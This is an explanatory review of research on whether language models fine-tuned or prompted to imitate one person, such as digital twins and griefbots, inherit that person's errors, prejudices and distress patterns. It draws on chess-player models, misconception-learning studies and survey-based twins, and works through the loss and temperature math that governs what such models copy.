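# Do Language Models Fine-Tuned on One Person's Writing Inherit That Person's Flaws?

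## How a model of one person is built and what it could inherit

A digital twin is a language model made to answer as a specific real person would. If the person has died, it is usually called a griefbot, deadbot or generative ghost. People build these models from emails, chat messages, diaries and letters, and mostly judge them by whether they sound like the person. But the writing also contains the person's repeated mistakes, their unfairness to particular people, and sometimes signs of depression or anxiety. It is unsettled whether a model that picks up the style also picks up the rest, and the answer depends partly on how the model was built.

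Jan Hendrik Kirchner, then a doctoral student, made an early model of one person, himself. During a two-week holiday he fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its output). Kirchner gathered about 50 megabytes of text from a decade of email, WhatsApp, Telegram, Facebook and his note-taking program, Roam Research, and ran the training on Google's cloud computers. He named the result #IAN and described it in *Making of #IAN*.

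Some of the output was recognisably Kirchner's. The model brought up effective altruism, a movement he had been thinking about a lot, where he thought a model trained only on internet text would be unlikely to. Given the topic of political polarisation, it produced half-connected thoughts with references to writers he read, much like his unedited notes. Other output was poor. When asked for the capital of Spain, the model produced a long string of further questions. When Kirchner instead typed the beginning of a sentence for it to complete, the first completion was Seville and the second Madrid. He often ran a prompt several times and kept the best result.

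Kirchner wanted a useful tool and didn't look for his own faults in it, but his report shows why they would have been hard to find. The model gave Seville as the capital of Spain. Nothing suggests that Kirchner believes this, and GPT-J could have made the same mistake without being trained on his messages. Keeping only the best of several samples also discards much of the evidence of bad habits. To show that a model inherited an error, a researcher has to know how the model behaved before it was trained on the person's writing and how it behaves on average afterward.

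### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

Kirchner's method is one of three ways to build a model of one person. The simplest is prompting, which leaves the base model (the general language model, before anything about the person is added) unchanged. The builder puts facts about the person, or samples of their writing, into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, made prompted twins of 710 people who had taken part in recorded video calls with strangers. Each prompt contained the person's age, sex, education and self-rated personality scores, plus three excerpts of about 400 words from their calls.

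In retrieval, the builder stores all of the person's writing in a database. At each turn, software searches it for the passages closest to the user's message and adds them to the prompt. Some early griefbots used only the search. Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025) describes the bot that Eugenia Kuyda launched in 2016 from the messages of her dead friend Roman Mazurenko, and the "Fredbot" that Ray Kurzweil made in 2018 from his dead father's papers. Both replied with sentences the men had written. A bot of this kind can repeat a prejudice from the person's writing word for word, but it can't invent a new one.

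Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights using the person's writing. Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) built an email assistant this way in *Panza*. They first collected between 150 and 742 sent emails from each of nine writers and set aside a fifth of the emails for testing.

The developers next pair requests with the replies this person gave. A chat log already contains these pairs, since each incoming message has an answer underneath. An email often has no visible request, so the Panza team had an ordinary language model write one for each email, such as "Write an email to Joanne to set up a meeting on Wednesday", and paired it with the real text. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) describes a variant for speech in which the researchers added markers for timing and rhythm to the transcripts, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on the result. Kirchner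 seems to have cut his file into pieces of a fixed number of lines without pairing them, which probably explains why #IAN continued a question instead of answering it.

Pairing also determines what kind of reply the model learns to give. *Fine-tuning GPT3.5-turbo based on 140k slack messages* (Willison, 2023) describes how Ross Lazerowitz paid $83.20 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on 140,000 of his own messages from Slack, a workplace chat program. When he asked the model for a 500-word blog post, it replied, "Sure, I shall work on that in the morning".

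The training itself is next-word prediction. (Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.) The program shows the model a request x and the first words of the real reply, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The penalty, or loss, for the whole reply is

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the word the person actually wrote at position t. Suppose a writer ends her emails with "Onwards" and the base model gives that word a probability of 0.001. The penalty is 6.9. The program then nudges the weights so that the probability rises, and when it reaches 0.5 the penalty has fallen to 0.7. The same sum runs over every word of every reply. No term in it marks a word as witty, mistaken or cruel.

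After training, the builder samples answers from the model. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats, so one prompt can yield many different replies. A single appalling reply is therefore weak evidence of anything, since it may be a slip (an occasional random mistake) rather than an error that recurs across many samples.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models matched a writer's style far better than the base model with retrieval. Retrieval could bring in personal facts, but the emails still mostly didn't sound like the writer. Training on fewer than 100 emails was enough for a convincing imitation. According to guidance reproduced by Willison, fine-tuning suits styles and specialised tasks but is less reliable for recalling facts, which are better put in the prompt, where the model can use them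 like notes in an open-book exam. Builders can combine the two methods, as the Panza team did. But adding old emails to a tuned model's prompt made its content less accurate, apparently because the model reused them too freely, and the team had to include retrieved emails in the training to fix this.

### LoRA

Few people can afford to retrain every weight of a large model for one person. The common shortcut is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. A language model is largely a stack of big tables of numbers, and each table W turns an input x into an output Wx. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The output becomes

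Wx + BAx

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so before training the product BA adds nothing and the model behaves exactly like its base. Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

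A LoRA adapter is a small file, and training one takes so little compute that each person can have their own. Because the adapter is the only difference between the personal model and its base, researchers can isolate its effect by removing it and comparing the two.

An adapter may not teach a model the same things as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found in 2025 that LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computing, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives programmers instructions based on that result. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change a model's weights in structurally different ways. Plain LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning on style in the Panza tests. Finding no inherited flaws in a LoRA model therefore doesn't rule them out in a fully fine-tuned one.

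### What griefbots run on in 2026

Griefbots are often not fine-tuned on the dead person's data, although writers usually describe them as trained on it. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025), for example, defines them as systems "trained on the digital footprints people leave behind", which taken literally means fine-tuning.

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition but tests GPT-4 without changing its weights. Sixteen bereaved people each described someone they had lost, including their relationship and the person's personality and way of talking. A researcher entered each description into GPT-4 through the ordinary ChatGPT page, then lightly edited the replies and passed them on. The model's information about the dead person therefore came from the mourner.

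Home-made griefbots look much the same. Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 users in China for *Remember You*, and 20 of them had used a general chatbot such as Doubao or DeepSeek. The users in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) made theirs on Character.AI, a platform for invented characters. A man in *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* spent $30 on Botify, another companion platform, and gave it details of his cousin's personality, their shared memories and some pictures. Some people do fine-tune a model at home, though this takes more skill than typing a description. Willison's site also describes a man who fine-tuned the open model LLaMA on a seven-year group chat with his college friends.

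The commercial services are harder to classify. For the Scientific American article, a journalist recreated his father on Project December from a dozen or so emails and letters and a 100-word description, which fit easily into a prompt. StoryFile plays back prerecorded video interviews, and HereAfter AI works from recorded stories. You, Only Virtual asks customers to upload conversations, text messages and voice notes and to fill in long questionnaires, and its avatars reportedly become more like the person with use. That improvement could come from fine-tuning or from retrieval over a growing database. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*, from July 2026, describes start-ups that use emails, photos and voice recordings, but a list of materials doesn't show which method they use.

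How a model is built strongly affects which of a person's flaws it can inherit. If a daughter prompts a model with what she remembers of her father, it can pick up his habit of misjudging money only if she noticed the habit and mentioned it. If she fine-tunes a model on his sent mail, the training data includes every misjudgement he wrote there, whether or not she knows about it. Much of the research uses models prompted to imitate a person, so its results are indirect evidence about fine-tuned ones.

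### Five things that could carry over

"Flaws" is too broad a word for what might be in that sent mail. Ruth, an imaginary writer, runs a small building firm and has a few thousand sent emails.

| Kind of trait | What it looks like in Ruth's emails |
| --- | --- |
| Quirk | She signs off with "Onwards" and never uses a semicolon. |
| Opinion | She thinks an apprenticeship is worth more than a degree. |
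| Recurrent error | To take 20% sales tax off a price of £120 she subtracts 20% and gets £96. The right answer is £100. |
| Prejudice or cruelty | She offers women office work whatever job they applied for. |
| Distress pattern | When a client hasn't replied by evening, she writes that he has "obviously had enough" of her. |

A flaw here means a habit that harms Ruth's judgement or other people, such as the tax mistake or the treatment of women. A quirk is harmless, holding an opinion isn't a defect even if the opinion is wrong, and writing "Tuesday" for "Thursday" once is a slip. The distress pattern is a way of reading events that goes with depression, anxiety or paranoia. It would be wrong to count it against her character, but it still matters whether a model reproduces it. In *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being*, Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 mental health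 professionals and 6 prospective users about chatbots that imitate their own user. One danger they describe is that such a clone could reinforce the user's negative beliefs about themselves.

These traits don't appear equally often or equally clearly in the training data. "Onwards" ends every email, so it appears thousands of times. The tax mistake may appear in only a dozen emails, always alongside particular prices. The prejudice may never be stated in a sentence, and may appear only as a pattern across many replies to applicants. A model could plausibly learn the sign-off perfectly but miss the mistake and the prejudice, so a test of style can't replace a test for errors.

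It is sometimes hard to tell a quirk from a flaw. Suppose Ruth answers most requests with "I'll do that first thing tomorrow". The phrase is a courtesy if she does it, but if the work regularly turns up a week late, she is breaking promises to people who depend on her. Her emails record the promise but may never record the work, so nobody can tell which it is from the corpus alone. Lazerowitz's model offered to start in the morning, which was ambiguous in the same way. Whether a habit is a flaw can also depend on the audience. Jason Gowin, a comedian and one of the people in *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?*, had uploaded his stand-up routines to the avatar his family calls Robo-Dad, and it once told his young son a lewd joke that was part of his style on stage.

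### The transfer ratio

To compare studies that measure such different things, it helps to have one yardstick. The one used from here on is a simple fraction, made for this purpose and not an established measure in the field:

transfer ratio = (personal model − base) ÷ (person − base)

All three scores must come from the same test. Suppose judges read replies to a set of awkward customer complaints and rate their harshness from 0 to 10. The base model averages 3, Ruth's real replies average 6, and the model fine-tuned on her emails averages 3.9. The ratio is (3.9 − 3) ÷ (6 − 3), or 0.3, so fine-tuning has moved the model's score three tenths of the way from the base model's to Ruth's. A ratio of 0 means no transfer, 1 means full transfer, above 1 means the model's score has moved past Ruth's, and below 0 means it has moved away from hers.

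The fraction is undefined when the person and the base model have the same score. If Ruth also scored 3, the denominator would be zero, and the test could not distinguish a perfect copy of Ruth from a model that had learned nothing about her. Scores that are almost equal are worse in practice, because the fraction then gives a number that looks meaningful. If Ruth scores 3.1 and her model scores 3.4, the ratio is 4, but the effect may be noise in the ratings. In such cases, only the raw scores are worth reporting.

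The result could also mislead because fine-tuning on anyone's emails may make a model blunter. People write shorter and less polite emails than a chatbot does. To check for this, researchers can fine-tune the same base model on another writer whose own replies score about 3, then run the test again. If that model also scores 3.9, the 0.3 difference is not specific to Ruth.

Ye and colleagues give a good reason to insist on this. They also tested twins with a LoRA adapter trained on the speech of all their participants together. These twins repeated a whole sentence of four or more words in 74% of simulated calls, compared with 6% for the prompted twins and none for the real speakers. The ratio for repetition is about −11. Someone who saw the output of only one twin with the adapter might have mistaken the repetition, which came from the training, for a habit of the person it modeled.

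A sound test needs comparisons with both the base model and another person, because neither is enough by itself. Ye and colleagues also made a steering vector for each person, a set of numbers added to the model's internal state while it generates text. The model predicted each person's speech better with their own vector than with someone else's, but it did just as well with no vector.

Panza compared style across writers using MAUVE, which scores how closely a body of machine text resembles a body of human text, with 1 as the maximum. Each tuned model scored between 0.6 and 1.0 on its own writer's emails and close to 0 on everyone else's. This is good evidence that the models learned their style from the individual writers, but it doesn't show whether a model would also inherit Ruth's arithmetic.

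There are three views on whether a model inherits a person's flaws. The first is that the model copies flaws by the same process as style, so the ratios for both should be near 1. The second is that the base model's general training smooths flaws away, so their ratios should be near 0 even where quirks score high. The third is that fine-tuning exaggerates the person into a type, so the ratios for the most conspicuous traits should be above 1.

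## The view that a model copies a person's flaws along with the style

Suppose Ruth tells a client, "Without the tax that's £96. Onwards", and the figure is wrong. Fine-tuning on this message makes the wrong figure and the harmless sign-off more likely in the same way. People who expect flaws to carry over think this is nearly enough to show that they do, because a model that learns what Ruth tends to write learns her errors along with her style.

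### An exact copy has the lowest loss

A little algebra makes the argument precise. Take one recurring request, a client asking what a £120 job costs without the 20% tax. Let p(y) be the share of the time that Ruth gives the answer y, and q(y) the probability that the model assigns to it. Over many emails, the average penalty is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

It splits into two parts:

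H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log (p(y) / q(y))

The first part depends only on Ruth, so training can't change it. The second part can't fall below zero. For any positive number z, log z is at most z − 1, and putting q(y)/p(y) in place of z gives

Σ p(y) log (q(y) / p(y)) ≤ Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) = 0

The left-hand side is the second part with its sign reversed, and it equals zero only if q(y) = p(y) for every answer. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often Ruth gives each answer, including her mistaken ones.

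Suppose she writes £96 in 70% of these emails and £100, the right answer, in the other 30%. If the base model gives £96 a probability of 5%, its average penalty is 2.11. Raising that probability to 50% cuts the penalty to 0.69. The penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when the probability is 70%, and it rises to 0.93 at 95%. A model that was certain of the right answer would have an infinite penalty.

This result shows where the lowest loss lies, but not that a real training run gets there. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) relies on the result in a proof about chess models, and assumes unlimited data and a learner that can fit any pattern. If Ruth's corpus is 3,000 emails of 100 words with a dozen wrong prices, the wrong prices are one word in 25,000, and training may well end before the model has learned them.

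### Habits harden and accidents vanish

Even a model that has learned Ruth's 70% exactly may not print £96 in 70% of its replies. Before drawing each word, the software usually adjusts the probabilities with a setting called temperature, written T:

p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) ÷ Σ p(z)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the software squares every probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the tax mistake, 0.7 squared is 0.49 and 0.3 squared is 0.09, so the chance of £96 rises to 0.49 ÷ 0.58, or about 84%. When Ruth means Thursday, she types "Tuesday" 5% of the time. Squaring 0.05 and 0.95 gives 0.0025 and 0.9025, so the chance of this slip falls to about 0.3%.

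| Temperature | Error she makes 70% of the time | Error she makes 40% of the time | Slip she makes 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 16% | under 0.001% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The table assumes that each mistake has only one alternative. In that case, a lower temperature makes whatever she does more than half the time more common and the rest less common, so it would partly correct an error she makes 40% of the time.

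Lowering the temperature can also make a minority habit the majority one if the alternatives vary in wording. Suppose 40% of Ruth's replies to women who apply for site work open with the same prejudiced stock sentence about the front office, and the other 60% are fair replies split evenly among three openings. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that had learned these frequencies would use the stock sentence 57% of the time, because a lower temperature favors the most common wording and each fair opening appears in only 20% of the replies.

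Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, a conceptual paper on personality clones, argues that a clone should match the whole range of responses a person might give, with their probabilities. By that standard, a low-temperature model of Ruth is inaccurate because it makes her tax mistake too reliably and almost never mistypes a day. If the base model hardly ever made the tax mistake at the same temperature, the transfer ratio for that mistake would be about 1.2, which looks like exaggeration even though the weights contain an exact copy. Anyone who reports a ratio above 1 should also report the temperature.

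### Many writers and one writer

One objection to this view is that general language models learn from millions of people who get things wrong, yet they answer many questions better than most of those people. If training copies errors, these models should make many more mistakes than they do.

Zhang and colleagues studied this puzzle by training chess models from scratch on the written moves of games from Lichess, a free chess site, leaving out every player above a certain rating. One model saw only players rated up to 1000, and another only players rated up to 1300. With the temperature close to zero, both played at around 1500, better than anyone in their training data. On Lichess, a player with a 200-point lead should win about three games in four.

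At a temperature of 1, under the paper's assumptions, the model can't outperform the best player it was trained on, because its probabilities are an average of all the players' probabilities. A low temperature turns that average into something like a majority vote. One weak player overlooks a threat to the queen and another misjudges an endgame, but most of them avoid the blunder in any given position, so the most common move is decent. Zhang and colleagues found that the improvement from lowering the temperature came mostly from a small number of positions where the better move mattered a lot.

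A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't get past 1500. Zhang and colleagues think the reason is a lack of variety, and they found that players' choices in common positions became more alike as the rating limit rose. Random errors may account for the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not for the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. If so, players rated 1500 share many of their remaining mistakes, and a vote among them can't remove a mistake that most of them make.

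Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the same idea in text. They invented a world of fictional people and places and created simulated experts, each of whom knew some of the facts and held fixed false beliefs about the rest. Then they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by these experts. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. About 20 experts agreed on the true answer to each question, while the other 80 gave many different false answers. At temperature 1, the model was only about as accurate as a single expert.

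Ruth's emails are like a corpus from one of these experts. All the answers in them are hers, and her answer to the tax question is mostly £96. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model trained on one person who gives the right answer most of the time, and otherwise picks at random, will outperform that person at a low enough temperature. But the proof covers only slips, not a mistake that is the person's usual answer. The success of general models at outperforming their sources is therefore no reason to expect the same of a model of one person.

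### Models of single chess players

Chess is a good place to look for inherited flaws because a chess program can measure how bad each move is. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) started from Maia, a neural network that predicts which move a typical human of a given strength will play, mistakes included. Maia isn't a language model, but fine-tuning it is much like fine-tuning one, because it raises the probability of the move the person made.

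The researchers picked 400 Lichess players with ratings between 1000 and 2000 and at least 20,000 games each. For each player, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Maia on 80% of the games and tested it on games it hadn't seen. They ignored each side's first five moves, which players tend to repeat. The personal models predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best general version of Maia. Models of other players with fewer games show how much this gain depends on the amount of data.

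| Games the player had played | General Maia | Personal model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Next they sorted the moves by quality. A blunder was any move that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10%, and about 35% of moves did. Both kinds of model predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones, but the personal models were more accurate at every level of quality, including the worst blunders.

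The models also learned which mistakes each player makes. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 models on 100 games by one player and noted which model predicted the most moves. That player's own model came first 98.3% of the time, against 0.25% for a random guess. When they used only the blunders, the figure rose slightly, to 98.9%. A simpler classifier that used only how much each move hurt the player's position, and not the move itself, identified the right player only 1.4% of the time.

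This is the best evidence for the copying view, and it includes both comparisons a sound test needs, with the base model and with other people. But it only measures prediction. A personal model can predict a player's blunders better than Maia does and still blunder less often than the player when it chooses its own moves, so the accuracy figures don't provide a transfer ratio for blundering.

The effect is also small on any single move. By the paper's calculation, if the right model predicts 55% of moves and the others predict 50%, just under 20,000 moves are enough to pick the right one out of 400 with 90% confidence. Fewer were enough in practice, but a person would not notice a difference this small in an evening's conversation with a digital twin.

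### What later chess models add

The 2022 method needed about 5,000 games to outperform the general model, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. Later researchers have tried to reduce the data or computing required.

Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) modelled 47,864 chess players at once in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*. They trained a shared set of LoRA adapters and gave each player just 256 numbers that set the player's mix of adapters. Average accuracy rose from 54.4% to 59.0%, and came within 1% of separately fine-tuned models in a comparison. LoRA therefore doesn't seem to miss much that full fine-tuning would capture, at least in chess. The result also suggests that players differ largely in how they combine habits that many of them share.

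In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of games needed to 20. With those games, their model predicted 53.2% of a new player's moves, slightly under two percentage points more than its base model. The method first finds well-documented players whose moves resemble the newcomer's, then starts from a blend of them. The blend alone, before any tuning to the newcomer, raised accuracy from 50.1% to 51.7%. Some of the mistakes such a model predicts for a player may therefore be those of the similar players. A digital twin built the same way from a short diary could likewise have other people's flaws.

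Strong players have been harder to model. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had little success modeling grandmasters, and they suspect that a human-like model has less to learn from players who are nearly always right. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) froze the base model and trained one set of numbers for each of 16 twentieth-century champions, but this improved accuracy by only half a point.

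They argue that matching exact moves is a poor test of style because people don't always play the same move in the same position. When they let the model look ahead before moving, its move-matching accuracy fell from 45.5% to 26.3%, but by their own measure its moves overall became more like the champion's. They concede that the measure may partly reward smoothing, and they leave blunder rates to future work.

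The most recent of these studies shows that a builder can separate style from error. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) modelled eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen, from their games against players outside the group. Hanna then had the models play one another and compared the results with the real games between the eight, which were not used to build the models. One of the two methods reproduced the players' choice of openings well enough that the correct matching of models to players fitted best out of all 40,320 possible matchings.

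However, Hanna used Stockfish, a very strong chess program, to make bad moves less likely, because the base model had learned from players of all strengths. A move that lost the equivalent of one pawn became about seven times less likely relative to the best candidate. The preference for certain openings survived this, but many blunders presumably didn't. So although the training loss doesn't separate style from error, the finished system can. This requires an external way to recognise mistakes, and chess has an excellent one in Stockfish.

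### From chess to prose

A diary differs from a chess record in at least three ways that matter here.

One of them is the amount of data. Someone with 20,000 games has made hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions, all of the same kind. Even 1,000 games were too few: personal models trained on that many did worse than the general one, probably because they fitted accidents in the training games. Panza needed fewer than 100 emails, but only to imitate style, which shows in nearly every sentence.

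Prose also has no equivalent of Stockfish, the engine that can score moves in chess. A program can check Ruth's arithmetic, but it can't score her conclusion that a silent client has "obviously had enough" of her. To count such flaws, researchers have to rely on human judges or another language model, and either could miss a flaw or report one that isn't there.

Maia also has a different starting point from most chatbots. It learned from human games and already predicts human blunders, so tuning only has to shift its predictions from the usual mistakes to one player's. Most chatbots have had further training to be accurate and polite, which makes them less like Ruth before they are tuned on her emails. The main question for the view that flaws get smoothed away is how strongly that training keeps a chatbot from copying them.

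Tang and colleagues tried their chess method on prose. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model, on 100 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, then adapted it to 30 obscure authors using 1,000 to 3,000 tokens of each. With 2,000 tokens, starting from a blend of similar authors helped for 22 of the 30. But they measured only how well the models predicted each author's text. That score reflects vocabulary, punctuation and opinions as well as mistakes, so it could improve even if the model learned none of the author's mistakes.

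The closest equivalent to the chess test for written work comes from education, where researchers want models that make the mistakes students make. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, generated artificial examples of faulty reasoning and trained language models on them. The models became better at giving the wrong answers that follow from a particular misconception. So fine-tuning can teach errors, at least when the training data is built for that purpose.

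Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, looked more closely at what training data must contain for a model to learn a misconception. They wrote software that solves algebra problems step by step, either correctly or with one chosen mistake, such as turning 3(x + 4) into 3x + 4. They fine-tuned three small language models (4 to 8 billion parameters) to imitate a student with a single misconception. They counted the misconception as learned if the model made the mistake on at least 90% of the problems where it applied and solved at least 90% of the others correctly.

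Models trained only on examples of the mistake also made it on problems that the imagined student would have solved correctly. Mixing in correct solutions fixed this, and a quarter of the examples was enough. A real person's writing usually has correct work alongside the errors, so it may often meet this condition without anyone planning it.

Two other findings are less favourable to the copying view. When the training examples gave only final answers, the models didn't learn the misconception however many examples they saw. And when Liu and colleagues trained a model on ten misconceptions at once, 5 to 80 examples of each were too few for it to learn them reliably. The students were artificial and the models were small, so the numbers may not carry over to a real person's emails. But Ruth's dozen tax emails are near the bottom of that range. A model has some chance of learning her mistake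 if she shows the client how she took 20% off £120, but if she writes only the answer, "£96", it may learn to write "Onwards" and still get the tax right.

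## The view that the base model smooths a person's flaws away

Supporters of the smoothing view expect a model fine-tuned on Ruth's emails to sign off with "Onwards" and still get the tax right. The base model has already seen the correct way to take tax off a price many times, and its developers have usually trained it further to be accurate and polite. They argue that a few thousand emails are a small addition to this training, and may change how the model sounds without much changing what it knows or how it treats people.

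Language models tend towards a common style even when they are given someone's exact words. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, gave three models 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all written before ChatGPT came out, and asked for a polished version of each. The meaning hardly changed, but the texts became more alike. Variance in the complexity of the writing fell by 21 to 50%, depending on the model and the dataset. However, the models were asked to change the texts, so this is weaker evidence about a model asked to imitate someone.

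Training a model to be a good assistant seems to smooth away more of a person's flaws. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites a benchmark by Binz and colleagues in which this later stage of training made models from several families behave less like people.

### Person and base as a weighted average

The simplest way to write the smoothing view down is as a weighted average. If Ruth scores p on some trait and the base model scores b, her personal model scores

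m = w·p + (1 − w)·b

Solving for w gives (m − b) ÷ (p − b), which is the transfer ratio. The part of the trait that the model fails to reproduce is

p − m = (1 − w)(p − b)

If w is the same for every trait, each trait loses the same share of its distance from the base, so the traits furthest from the base lose the most distance. The figures below are invented and use w = 0.3.

| Habit | Base model | Ruth | Her model | Shortfall |
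| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens with "Hi" | 50% | 60% | 53% | 7 points |
| Blames the client for a delay | 2% | 22% | 8% | 14 points |
| Makes the tax mistake | 5% | 70% | 24.5% | 45.5 points |

Ruth's worst flaws are probably near the bottom of such a table, because developers work hardest to prevent false and cruel answers in a base model. Sampling can then hide the flaws that do transfer. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of the tax mistake falls from 24.5% to about 10%, and at a temperature close to 0 the model almost never makes it.

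There is no reason for w to be the same for every trait. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, think of the base model as a prior, meaning what one would expect of a person before knowing anything about them, which the personal data then updates. In the simplest version of this idea, the prior counts for as much as k emails, Ruth supplies n relevant ones, and

w = n ÷ (n + k)

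Suppose k is 100. "Onwards" appears in 3,000 emails, so its w is 0.97. The tax question comes up in 12, so its w is 0.11, and the model makes the mistake only 12% of the time. Fine-tuning doesn't literally follow this formula, and nobody knows the right k, but the formula shows how one learning process could copy a quirk almost perfectly and mostly miss a flaw. It also fits the mathematical result that an exact copy has the lowest loss, since w approaches 1 as the number of relevant emails grows.

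### Twins built from 500 answers

Peng and colleagues looked for this shrinkage in prompted twins of 1,784 Americans. Each person had spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. To make each twin, the researchers put all of that person's answers into GPT-4.1's prompt and told the model to allow for human "cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". They then ran 19 new studies on subjects from hiring algorithms to fake news, asking the people and their twins the same questions. They had registered the studies and their 164 outcomes in advance.

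They scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's and the person's answers, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7 the range is 6, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers have twins that gave higher answers. It is 1 if the answers line up perfectly and 0 if there is no relation.

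Peng and colleagues show that the two can differ, using an example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate how little control they feel they have.

| | First person | Second person | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real answers | 2 | 4 | | |
| Twins given only demographics | 3 | 3 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Twins given all the answers | 3 | 5 | 0.83 | 1 |

The second pair of twins puts the two people in the right order but is off by a full point on each. The result was similar for the real question about control, where the extra data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

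Averaged over all the outcomes, the results were much less impressive.

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Moving from demographics to the full set of answers made no statistically detectable difference to accuracy. A correlation of 0.20 is about as strong as the one between people's height and their intelligence. For someone who wants a twin of one particular person, the accuracy column matters more than the correlation, because a harsh man's twin can be harsher than his neighbour's twin even when both are far too mild.

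Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five distortions. The first, insufficient individuation, is shrinkage. If every twin were a weighted average of its person and a fixed base, the spread of the twins' answers would be w times the spread of the people's. The twins did vary less than the people on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

However, the weighted average can't fully explain the model's answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers without personal data were on average 0.266 away from the person's, and adding the data moved them by 0.175. If all of that movement had been towards the person, the gap would have fallen to 0.091, but it fell only to 0.252. Some of the other movement must be chance, since both people and models vary from one answer to the next, but some of it was towards a type of person.

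The second distortion is stereotyping. The full twins' answers were closer to those of twins given only the demographics (0.132 away) than to the real people's. For instance, the twins exaggerated how strongly liberals favoured government regulation of fees and surcharges. If the base model is more moderate than the person, shrinkage toward it can't produce an answer more extreme than the person's own.

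The third distortion is representation bias, meaning that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics, and moderate religious attendance. Smoothing would have this effect if these people already answer much as the base model does. People with unusual views, whose answers would be changed most by averaging, would then get the least accurate twins.

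Peng and colleagues call the fourth distortion ideological bias. The twins were more likely than the people they modeled to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and they objected less to hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. Real participants rated political donors lower for giving to both parties, especially when the motive looked selfish, while the twins judged these donors less harshly and sometimes approved of them. A twin of a suspicious or punitive person would probably be milder than that person.

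But smoothing moves a twin towards the base model's habits, which can add flaws as well as remove them. Ye and colleagues used recorded video calls between strangers, who had rated how much they liked their partner on a scale from 1 to 7. The strangers' average rating was 6.0, while the prompted twins' ratings of the same partners were harsher, between 4.3 and 4.5. A single sentence stating the person's average past rating raised the twins' mean to 5.71.

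### Twins that know too much

The fifth distortion, hyper-rationality, bears most directly on errors like Ruth's. Where a question had a correct answer, the twins tended to give it even when the person didn't. They were much more accurate about fees in the marketplace and showed more knowledge of how recommendation algorithms work. On questions about handling numbers in business decisions, they mostly chose the textbook response. This happened even though the prompt included the person's scores on reasoning tests and told the model to allow for human limits.

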